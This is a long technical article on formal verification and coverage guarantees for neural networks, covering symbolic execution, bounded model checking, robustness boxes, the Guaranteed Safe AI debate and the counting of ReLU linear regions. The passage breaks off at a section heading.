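# Coverage guarantees for neural networks over inputs not fixed in advance

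## Programs, networks and what a coverage guarantee says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves on a whole set of inputs. Engineers developed it for circuits and ordinary software, where a person has written every instruction. A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by a training procedure, and its inputs are images, sensor readings or texts that nobody can list beforehand. A coverage guarantee for a network states that a condition on the output, called the property, holds for every input in an exactly described collection, called the input set, or that the property fails with no more than a certain probability.

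Most confidence in software comes from testing, which shows what a program does only on the sample of inputs tested. A proof covers the whole input set, but someone has to write a precise specification and then carry the proof through. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, treated testing and proving as two extremes and proposed a method in between. That method is still a simple example of how a finite amount of work can cover infinitely many inputs.

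### Symbolic execution

Take a program of three lines whose input x is an integer:

```
read x
if x > 5 then y = x - 5 else y = 0
return y
```

A test with x = 7 returns 2. Symbolic execution runs the same lines on a symbol, say *a*, that stands for any integer. After the first line x holds *a*. The second line compares *a* with 5, and since nothing known about *a* settles the comparison, the execution forks and follows both branches. Each branch keeps a record of the assumption behind it. This record is the path condition: the constraints on the input that make the program follow one particular path. The program has two of them:

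- *a* > 5, with return value *a* − 5;
- *a* ≤ 5, with return value 0.

Suppose the property is y ≥ 0. On the first path, *a* > 5 implies *a* − 5 > 0, and on the second path the output is 0. Every integer satisfies exactly one of the two conditions, so these two arguments prove the property for all integers. Now suppose the property is y ≤ 100. A solver, which is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or shows that none exist, looks for an *a* with *a* > 5 and *a* − 5 > 100. It returns a value such as 106, which is a failing test case.

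The paths of a program form a tree, with a fork wherever a branch depends on the input. King shows that at least one real input follows each completed path and that no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths. If the inputs never affect which instructions run, as in his example of a procedure that adds three numbers, the tree has a single path and one symbolic run covers every input. Loops can make the tree infinite. His procedure for raising X to the power Y runs its loop Y times, so with a symbolic Y the tree forks at Y ≥ 1, again at Y ≥ 2, and so on. Binary search over an array has the same problem, which King avoided in the usual way, by fixing the array's size. For an array of five elements, the tree has eleven completed paths, and his system could generate them all.

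Checking the property at the end of every path proves the program correct if the tree is finite. If a loop makes the tree infinite, the check never finishes, and a proof needs an inductive argument about the loop.

King acknowledged that he was describing an ideal. He assumed integers of any size and a theorem prover that could settle every branch, which cannot exist for most programming languages. With unbounded integers, the proof that y ≥ 0 would still be valid if the second line of the program above added 5 instead of subtracting it. But on a machine that stores integers in 32 bits and wraps round on overflow, x = 2,147,483,647 would give a negative y.

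### Bounded model checking

Another way to handle loops is to search only the first k steps of a run, but exhaustively. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced this method, called bounded model checking, for systems with finitely many states, such as circuits. Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda later extended it to software, according to *Bounded Model Checking*, a web page at Johannes Kepler University Linz.

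Consider a loop around a three-bit counter c, which can hold the values 0 to 7. The counter starts at 0. On each turn the loop reads an input bit b, either 0 or 1, and adds it to c, with 7 + 1 wrapping round to 0. The property is that c never exceeds 4. To check the first four turns, one unrolls the loop, which means writing out a separate copy of its body for each turn:

c₀ = 0, c₁ = c₀ + b₁, c₂ = c₁ + b₂, c₃ = c₂ + b₃, c₄ = c₃ + b₄

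One more constraint requires that at least one of c₁ to c₄ exceeds 4. A solver searches for bits that satisfy all the constraints. It finds none, because four additions of at most 1 cannot exceed 4, so the property holds for all sixteen input sequences of length four. With k = 5, the solver returns five 1s, which violate the property because c₅ = 5.

Finding no violation within k steps does not rule out a violation at step k + 1. Biere and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, because a condition may hold in every state up to step k, on a path that has not yet looped back on itself, and still fail in the next state.

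For a finite system, there is a k large enough that finding no violation within k steps rules out violations at every later step. The diameter of a system is the smallest number d such that any state reachable from another is reachable from it in at most d steps. The counter's diameter is 7, so if the search had found no violation for any k up to 7, none could have existed at any later step. But a system with n Boolean variables can have 2ⁿ states, and Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute its diameter. In their experiments, they established both the property and a sufficient bound for a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers, but they had no such bound for a circuit that shares one resource among several users and could report only that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 existed. A system with real-valued states has infinitely many states, which is why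 guarantees for all time usually rest on induction.

### The small-scope hypothesis

People who check software designs often stop at a small size anyway, relying on the small-scope hypothesis that most bugs show up in some small counterexample. Jackson's *Alloy* (2019) describes a language for software designs and a tool that looks for counterexamples up to a size, or scope, that the designer picks. A scope of five allows at most five objects of each type. One relation between five objects and five others has 2²⁵ possible values, and a design with five such relations has about 10³⁷ states, but a solver can often search them without visiting each one.

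This is a heuristic with empirical support. *Alloy* cites case studies in which, in hindsight, a small scope would have caught every bug found. Marinov, Andoni and colleagues (2003) ran a more controlled check in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*. They planted faults in correct Java programs, ran each faulty version on every valid input up to a given size, and recorded which faults were detected. For a search tree, inputs of up to five nodes were enough to execute every statement in the code, but catching every planted fault that changed the program's behaviour took inputs of up to six. Small inputs were therefore enough, but a tester who stopped on reaching full statement coverage would have missed at least one of these faults.

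Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, repeated the exercise for a family of logic programs and again found that a fairly small scope often caught all the planted faults. They also proved that, even for a restricted class of logic programs, no algorithm can decide whether passing every test up to size n implies correctness, so the hypothesis cannot become a general theorem. For some formulas, however, Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* sketches a result that gives a threshold size. If no counterexample exists at that size, none exists at all. Anyone who stops at a small size should know whether such a theorem justifies the choice or only experience does.

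This evidence also comes from programs that people wrote. The faults that Oetsch and colleagues planted imitate programmers' mistakes, such as a missing rule, a wrong variable name or a bound that is off by one. Such mistakes tend to cause failures on small inputs as well as large ones. A trained network has no handwritten lines where they could occur, and an image classifier takes images of one fixed size, so it has no smaller inputs to test exhaustively first. A language model does accept short prompts, but this evidence gives no reason to expect that its failures on long prompts will also appear on short ones.

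### Neural networks and language models

A feed-forward network is a function that turns a list of n real numbers into a list of m real numbers. Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, describe the standard construction. The network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes the outputs v₁, …, v_p of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function:

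output = ReLU(w₁v₁ + … + w_p v_p + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. In a classifier, the final layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The softmax function can turn the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so that they can be used as probabilities.

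A single ReLU unit with weight 1 and bias −5 computes max(0, x − 5). This is the three-line program from above, with the same two paths, except that x can now be any real number. Gopinath and colleagues use this correspondence to run symbolic execution on whole networks, but Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021) warn in *NeuroSPF* that leaving every input symbolic will probably not scale.

A language model processes text that software has cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for each possible next token. To produce a response, a surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, calls the model again, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities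 of its steps. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 after some prompt, and gives the end marker a probability of 0.5 after "yes", the response "yes" has probability 0.3.

A language model can give many different responses to a single prompt. Anyone making a claim about the model therefore has to specify whether the property concerns the next-token probabilities, the one response produced by a fixed rule for picking tokens, or every response with a nonzero probability.

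### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it is designed for. Neither is worth much alone. For example, a method that always returns "don't know" is sound but never proves anything.

Many useful methods are sound but incomplete, meaning that everything they prove is true but they cannot prove every true statement. Suppose a method tracks only the range of each quantity, and the program computes y = x − x for x between 0 and 1. The true result is always 0. Because the method doesn't track that the two x's are the same number, it can only show that y lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove that y ≤ 0.5, although this is true.

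Bounded model checking is sound and complete for deciding whether a finite system can reach a violation within k steps. It is unsound to conclude from an empty search that no violation ever occurs, unless k reaches a bound such as the system's diameter. Usage of these terms varies. Lecturers at the University of Washington call bounded search "unsound" in their course slides because it can miss counterexamples, while others call it sound because every counterexample it returns is real.

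### Three meanings of "covered"

A single unit, y = max(0, x − 5), is enough to show the difference between three claims that are all called coverage. Suppose the inputs are all real numbers from 0 to 106 and the property is y ≤ 100. The property fails only when x is above 105.

Structural coverage is the share of a program's or network's parts (statements, units, paths) that a test set has exercised. The tests x = 3 and x = 7 put the unit in its off and on states respectively, so together they achieve full structural coverage, and both pass. This doesn't guarantee correct behavior on untested inputs, and the search-tree experiment of Marinov and colleagues shows the same limitation in ordinary code.

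Region coverage is a proof that the property holds at every point of the input set. No such proof exists here, and a complete method would return a counterexample, such as x = 105.5. If the input set is limited to the numbers from 0 to 105, the proof takes one line, because y never exceeds 100.

Probability coverage is a bound on the probability of a violation under a stated distribution of inputs or responses. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 106, a violation has probability 1/106, a little under 1%. That may be all an engineer needs, but the bound is guaranteed only for the stated distribution. If the inputs in use cluster around 105.5, almost every one of them could be a violation, even though the 1% figure is still correct for the uniform distribution.

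### Unbounded inputs

"Infinitely many inputs" covers several different situations, and a method that copes with one may be useless for another.

- An input can take infinitely many real values within limits, as when a pixel's brightness lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The infinity by itself does little harm. Two inequalities describe the whole range, and a solver can reason about the inequalities.
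- Real values can also have no limits. The unit above satisfies y ≥ 0 for every real x, so some properties survive, but no ceiling on y does. A method that starts from the range of each input and works forward has nothing to start from.
- Sequences can have any length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of exactly ten tokens, a finite number far beyond listing. Without a cap on length the prompts are infinite in number, and they no longer share a fixed set of input variables about which to write constraints.
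- Runs can have any duration. A network that steers a vehicle affects what its sensors will register a moment later, and the cycle has no last step. Each input may be a short list of numbers within known limits, and the guarantee must still hold for the counter's sixth turn and its six-millionth.

These situations combine. A chat assistant receives messages of any length over any number of turns.

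Sometimes nobody can write down the input set, and no choice of method removes this problem. The set of all 28 by 28 arrays of brightness values between 0 and 1 is exactly defined, but no one has a formula for the arrays that a person would recognise as a handwritten 3, for all photographs of pedestrians, or for all requests for dangerous advice. In practice people substitute something they can define, such as every image within a small distance of some known examples, or a distribution they can sample from. The guarantee then holds for the substitute. Whether it also holds for the photographs a car's camera will take depends on how well the substitute matches them, which the proof does not establish.

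## Stating the inputs and the property

A region-coverage proof establishes a statement of the form "for every x in X, the output satisfies P", where X is the input set and P is the property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, split this statement into a precondition, which an input must meet to belong to X, and a postcondition, which the output must then meet. A verifier either proves the statement, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. People must still choose X and P, and even a correct proof is of little use if they choose badly.

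Writing down the inputs and the property correctly takes some care. Tools in the field's annual competition read a specification as the description of a counterexample, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. To prove that y = max(0, x − 5) never exceeds 100 for x between 0 and 105, one asks the tool for an x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 105 and y > 100. The property holds if no such x exists. If a typing error turns the range into "x ≥ 105 and x ≤ 0", no number meets both conditions, so the tool would report this or any other property as proven. Anyone judging a proof should therefore check that X contains at least one input.

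### A small box around one data point

For image classifiers, a common choice of X is a small neighbourhood of one image x whose correct label y is known. X contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a radius ε, so it is a box centred on x with one dimension per pixel. P requires that y gets the highest score for every image in X. This property is called local robustness. An image in the box that gets a different label is an adversarial example.

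Consider an image with only two pixels, of brightness a and b, and a classifier that outputs "left" if a is larger and "right" if b is larger. The image (0.7, 0.3) has the label "left". If each brightness can change by up to ε = 0.1, a is at least 0.6 and b is at most 0.4, so the output is "left" everywhere in the box of possible images. With ε = 0.2, the box just reaches (0.5, 0.5), where a and b are equal, and any larger box contains images for which the output is "right". Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this distance to the decision boundary the maximal safe radius. It is 0.2 when distance is the largest change to either pixel, and about 0.28 when distance is measured in a straight line.

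The shape of X also determines which attacks the proof covers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel turns green. A box of radius 0.1 excludes such a large change to a pixel, so a proof over that box would not rule the attack out. To cover one-pixel attacks on a 28 by 28 greyscale image, X would have to be a union of 784 boxes, each letting a different pixel vary and fixing the others.

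Local robustness also assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the box. This is reasonable for tiny changes to a clear photograph, but assuming it for larger changes means making a judgement about images that nobody has looked at.

### A box in physical units

When the inputs are physical measurements, an engineer can write X from the situation of interest, without starting from a data point. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate its very large table of advice. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose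 their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

One of the ACAS Xu properties concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input set is this box:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | 3.10 to 3.14 radians (π) |
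| The aircraft's own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| The intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

The property is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. A counterexample is a point in the box where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four.

A pilot or regulator can read this specification and dispute it, which is hard to do with a box around an image. They might notice that the box excludes an intruder at 1,801 feet, or that headings wrap round at π. An intruder whose course is 0.01 radians to the other side of head-on has a relative heading of about −3.13, so it is also outside the box, although the danger is the same. The property is weak because it allows any of the four turns, so a network that turned the aircraft the wrong way every time would satisfy it. Proving the property shows that the network advises a turn for every input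 in the box, but not that the turn prevents a collision.

### A box in an embedding space

A sentence can't be changed by 0.1 as a pixel value can, so a common approach is to use an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, and X can then be a box of such lists. Several tools in the report by Kaulen and colleagues attempted the safeNLP benchmark, which takes this approach with a classifier that has 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. One of the benchmark's tasks is to recognise when people are asking whether they are talking to a machine, however they phrase the question.

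The classifier is small enough to analyse exactly, but it is unclear what a box of embeddings means in terms of sentences. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that an embedding has two dimensions and that three sentences have these embeddings:

- "Are you a robot?" is at (0.50, 0.20).
- "Am I talking to a person?" is at (0.31, 0.44).
- "Are you a plumber?" is at (0.55, 0.30).

A box of radius 0.05 around the first sentence contains neither of the others, so a proof over that box does not cover an obvious paraphrase. A box of radius 0.25 contains the paraphrase, but it also contains the question about plumbers, which should get a different label. A good classifier should therefore violate the property "every point in the box gets the label *asks about robots*" for the larger box.

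Researchers call this mismatch between boxes and meanings the embedding gap. It also works in the other direction. A box contains infinitely many points, but there are only finitely many sentences of up to, say, fifty words, so almost no point in the box is the embedding of such a sentence. If a verifier finds a violation at a point that matches no sentence, the proof fails even though the classifier may handle every real sentence correctly.

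A better method is to collect several paraphrases and draw the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. In the example, the smallest box around the two questions about robots runs from 0.31 to 0.50 in one dimension and from 0.20 to 0.44 in the other, which excludes the message about the plumber. A new paraphrase can still land outside the box, but this is easy to check for any message by computing its embedding and comparing each number with the box's limits. A system could rely on the proof for messages inside a proven box and treat all others with more caution. The number of real messages that land inside can only be measured from data.

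### How much of the space the boxes fill

It is tempting to measure coverage by volume. An image of a handwritten digit with 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, so the space of all possible images has volume 1. A box of radius 0.1 has sides of length 0.2, or shorter where it meets the edge of the space, and so fills at most

0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the space. MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, has 60,000 training images. Even if none of their boxes overlapped, together they would fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the space.

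Larger boxes still cover little of the input space. At a radius of 0.49, one box fills at most 0.98⁷⁸⁴, or about a ten-millionth, of the space. At a radius of 0.5, robustness becomes impossible because the uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies in every box. These include boxes around a 3 and an 8, and no classifier can give the image both labels.

But volume is a poor measure of how useful a proof is. An array of pixels picked uniformly at random looks like static, and mislabelling static rarely matters. Suppose people will write 10¹⁵ more digits, and a verifier proves robustness in a box around each one. The proofs would cover every future handwritten digit, but the boxes would fill at most 10⁻⁵³³ of the space. Similarly, the ACAS Xu box above fills about one part in 40 million of the ranges that the networks accept, but it contains head-on encounters at close range, which are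 a large part of why anyone installs such a system.

A more useful figure is the share of inputs the network receives in use that fall inside a box where the property has been proven. This share is probably low for small boxes around training images. Shifting a digit one pixel to the side can change pixels at the edge of a stroke from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The shifted image is then far outside the box, although a person would still read the same digit.

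### Properties that nobody can formalise

So far P has been a comparison of scores, but a property can also compare two runs of a program (raising an applicant's income never lowers their credit score) or describe a sequence of states (a robot never enters a marked area). In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) include both kinds among the properties that a formal specification can express. They also consider how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, but find no satisfactory answer.

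Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so defining harmful advice would take a detailed model of the world. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings.

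Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the alternatives on a scale. Near the bottom, human judges rely on their intuitions, or an AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language. The middle levels include handwritten formal rules for narrow properties and logical formulas in which a trained network stands for a concept such as "pedestrian". The top level, which nobody is close to writing, would be a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context.

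An undefined property can be replaced with an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether a response is acceptable. The oracle could be a list of banned words, or a trained network that stands for the concept, such as a classifier with a fixed threshold or a second language model with fixed instructions. The claim becomes "for every x in X, the oracle accepts the response to x", which is exact and could in principle be proved.

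The oracle's mistakes affect what such a proof implies about harm. Rejecting some harmless responses makes the claim harder to prove but doesn't weaken what a proof implies about harm. If the oracle accepts some harmful responses, however, the claim can be true of a model that gives harmful responses. Suppose the oracle rejects any response that names one of 500 dangerous chemicals. A proof would guarantee that the model never uses those names, but the model could still describe one of the chemicals by its formula.

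The oracle's measured error rate may not apply to the model's own responses. Suppose the oracle catches 990 out of 1,000 harmful responses that people have collected. The model's harmful responses may still come mostly from the kind it misses, especially if developers trained the model until the oracle stopped flagging its responses. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They suggest "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and so reject some safe responses to avoid accepting harmful ones.

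A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, but an engineer can say precisely that a car must not hit one. That property is about positions and speeds on a road, but the network outputs only numbers. A proof needs a mathematical description of the car, the road and the people on it to connect the two.

### Guarantees about effects in the world

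Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs that reach that far. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore accept a design or an action from an AI they do not trust if it came with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines and drones that will not operate without such a proof. They expect the software that eventually runs to be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and proofs.

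Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general scheme called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They point out that proofs about outcomes need a world model, because without one it is possible to verify only relations between inputs and outputs. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe stresses in reply to critics who thought the scheme promised a failure rate of zero.

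Such a guarantee can be no better than the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for one simple case. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%, even though the proof has no gaps. With ε at one in a million, it is 99.9%. Nobody can derive ε by proof, so it has to come from evidence about the world.

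In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson criticizes this part of the scheme, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules to reason from. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate it inside a human body, perhaps over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a body has trillions of more complicated ones. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state in far more detail than anyone can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they propose to infer the initial conditions from data and make cautious allowance for what remains unknown.

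In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones with verification in mind. The second point is stronger. Knowing the laws that govern particles does not give engineers a usable model of a human cell, and another commenter noted that the approximations linking one level of physics to the next are specific to each application. Designing for verification does work for software, within limits. A third commenter pointed out that programmers can prove what their own program does, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, they would need a description of every server it might contact.

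Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature, and it does not need complete data about the starting conditions.

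She applies this to Dickson's virus. One could model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, instead of a whole body, and check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because the test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This answers the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would do. But the smaller model must also be sound, meaning that it never misses a pair of proteins that would let a virus in, and Ammann concedes that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one route to harm, and would not detect a DNA sequence that is dangerous because it encodes a toxin. A narrower property would be easier to guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot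 make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means those whose sequences are on an agreed list, the property is about strings of letters and needs no model of the body, though it offers no protection against a pathogen that is missing from the list.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the programme "vaporware". He complained that its advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He also thought that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs, as Ammann recommends. This last objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the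 world model matches reality, and monitoring is a way to check that.

The two sides are closer on scope than their tone suggests. Ammann agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build models of such systems that are both sound and tight enough to prove something useful. More argument is unlikely to settle that, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration.

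### Where the work stands in 2026

The programme Ammann now runs is the most direct attempt to provide one. ARIA, the British research agency, has committed £59 million to it, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple led the original plan, which was to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

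Much of that plan has changed. In late 2025 the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because, according to an interview it published (ARIA, 2025), general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, but existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to their scheduled end.

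ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not say that Dickson was right about world models. Still, the new focus avoids much of his criticism, because a program and the machine it runs on are far easier to describe exactly than a human body. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to carry out adversarial evaluation. If verified components withstand determined attackers, that will demonstrate the approach, at least for software. The programme ends in late 2027. Its tools are also meant to represent neural networks that control physical equipment, such as a power grid, but Ammann warns that proving directly that such a network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible.

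## Path conditions in a neural network

King's method found two path conditions in the three-line program because its second line chose between two instructions. The usual code for a neural network instead runs the same instructions in the same order for every input. It multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds the biases, replaces negative results with zero, and does the same for the next layer.

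Symbolic execution of this code gives a tree with a single path, as it did for King's procedure that adds three numbers. The path condition is empty, so every input satisfies it, and the output is one long formula with a "max" for every unit. This formula restates the network without simplifying it. Path coverage is also uninformative, because any single test exercises the only path.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of testing methods, observes that networks lack explicit control flow, which makes their symbolic encoding ambiguous. The analyst has to decide which operations count as branches. For ReLU networks, the natural choice is to treat each ReLU as a branch on whether its input is positive.

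### Reading each ReLU as an if-statement

ReLU(z) is equivalent to "if z > 0 then z else 0". *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) uses this to give rules for translating a whole network into a program. Each layer becomes one assignment that computes all the weighted sums, followed by one if-statement per unit. The number of layers is fixed, so the program has no loop of unknown length and its tree is finite. Max pooling, which image networks use to keep the largest of several values, similarly translates into comparisons.

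Each path is easy to track because a linear function of a linear function is again linear. However many layers a path has passed through, a matrix and a list of constants are enough to express the current values in terms of the inputs. Each if-statement adds one linear inequality to the path condition, and the path ends in a linear formula for the output. (Strictly the formula is affine, since it can include a constant.)

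This translation produces only programs in which the two branches of each conditional give the same value at the point where they meet. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) explains that the branches must agree there, and for a ReLU both give 0 at z = 0. An ordinary program can return 1 when x > 5 and 0 otherwise, but no ReLU network computes that function exactly, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

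### A network with two units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units whose outputs it adds together:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

As a branching program, it reads:

```
read x1, x2
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 - x2
if z1 > 0 then v1 = z1 else v1 = 0
if z2 > 0 then v2 = z2 else v2 = 0
return v1 + v2
```

Two if-statements give four paths. Each path corresponds to an activation pattern, which is a list of which units are on and which are off.

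| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Path condition | Output y | Part of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0 | 2x₁ | right |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | top |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0 | x₁ − x₂ | bottom |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | left |

The possible inputs form a square, and the units switch on and off along its two diagonals, which cut it into four equal triangles. The formulas for neighbouring triangles agree on the diagonal between them. For example, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ both equal 1 at (0.5, 0.5).

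Suppose the property is y ≤ 2. On the first path y = 2x₁, which is at most 2 because x₁ is at most 1. The formulas x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed 2 either, and on the last path y is 0, so the property holds at every point in the square. If the property is y ≤ 1.5 instead, a solver searches the first path for a point with 2x₁ > 1.5 and finds one such as (0.9, 0), where y = 1.8. For larger networks, a linear-programming solver checks each path by finding the largest value of its linear formula subject to the path's linear inequalities.

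A second layer makes the conditions depend on earlier branches. Suppose a third unit takes the previous output, with z₃ = y − 1. This unit is on when 2x₁ > 1 on the first path, when x₁ + x₂ > 1 on the second, and when x₁ − x₂ > 1 on the third. On the fourth path the condition is 0 > 1, which no input satisfies. Only seven of the eight on/off combinations of the three units are therefore feasible, meaning that at least one input produces each one. Unlike the first two units, the third switches along a bent line, which runs vertically through the right-hand triangle and turns by 45 degrees where it meets each diagonal.

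### Counting the paths

A network with N ReLUs has 2ᴺ combinations of on and off. Each ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units, so 300 ReLUs and

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

combinations. Most of them are infeasible, and for a single layer, geometry gives an upper limit on the rest. Each unit in the first layer switches where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs, this is a line in the plane. A new line crosses each of the k lines already there at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k + 1 stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing piece in two. Therefore n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, which is 4 for n = 2.

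With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the same argument in more dimensions adds up the ways of choosing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units out of 50:

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

The first layer can therefore produce at most 2,369,936 patterns out of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, or fewer than one in 400 million.

Additional layers undo much of this saving. Within each of those pieces, the second layer's sums are linear in the same five inputs, so the second layer can cut the piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones. Over six layers the limit is 2,369,936⁶, or about 2 × 10³⁸. This is far smaller than 2³⁰⁰, but a computer that checked a billion paths a second could still need more than 10²¹ years. Verifiers therefore compute bounds that show which units cannot switch anywhere in the input set. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that they need not branch on those units.

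The true number of paths is hard to find and depends on what one counts. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions of "linear region" in earlier papers, and these definitions can give different counts. For example, a network with one input x and output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has three activation patterns: only the first unit is on for positive x, only the second is on for negative x, and both are off only at x = 0. But the output is x everywhere, so the network computes only one linear function.

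*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) leaves out patterns that occur only on such thin slices, and each remaining pattern then belongs to exactly one region. The omitted patterns aren't needed to prove a property such as y ≤ 2. The output is continuous, so if the property holds throughout the full-sized regions, it also holds on the boundaries between them.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard whichever definition is used, even for networks with one hidden layer. An efficient method for all such networks would also solve a large family of counting problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution. With more hidden layers, even a rough estimate cannot be computed efficiently in the worst case, unless common assumptions about computation are wrong. Anyone who claims that a test set covers 80% of a large network's feasible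 paths should therefore be able to explain how they got the total.

### Following the path of one input

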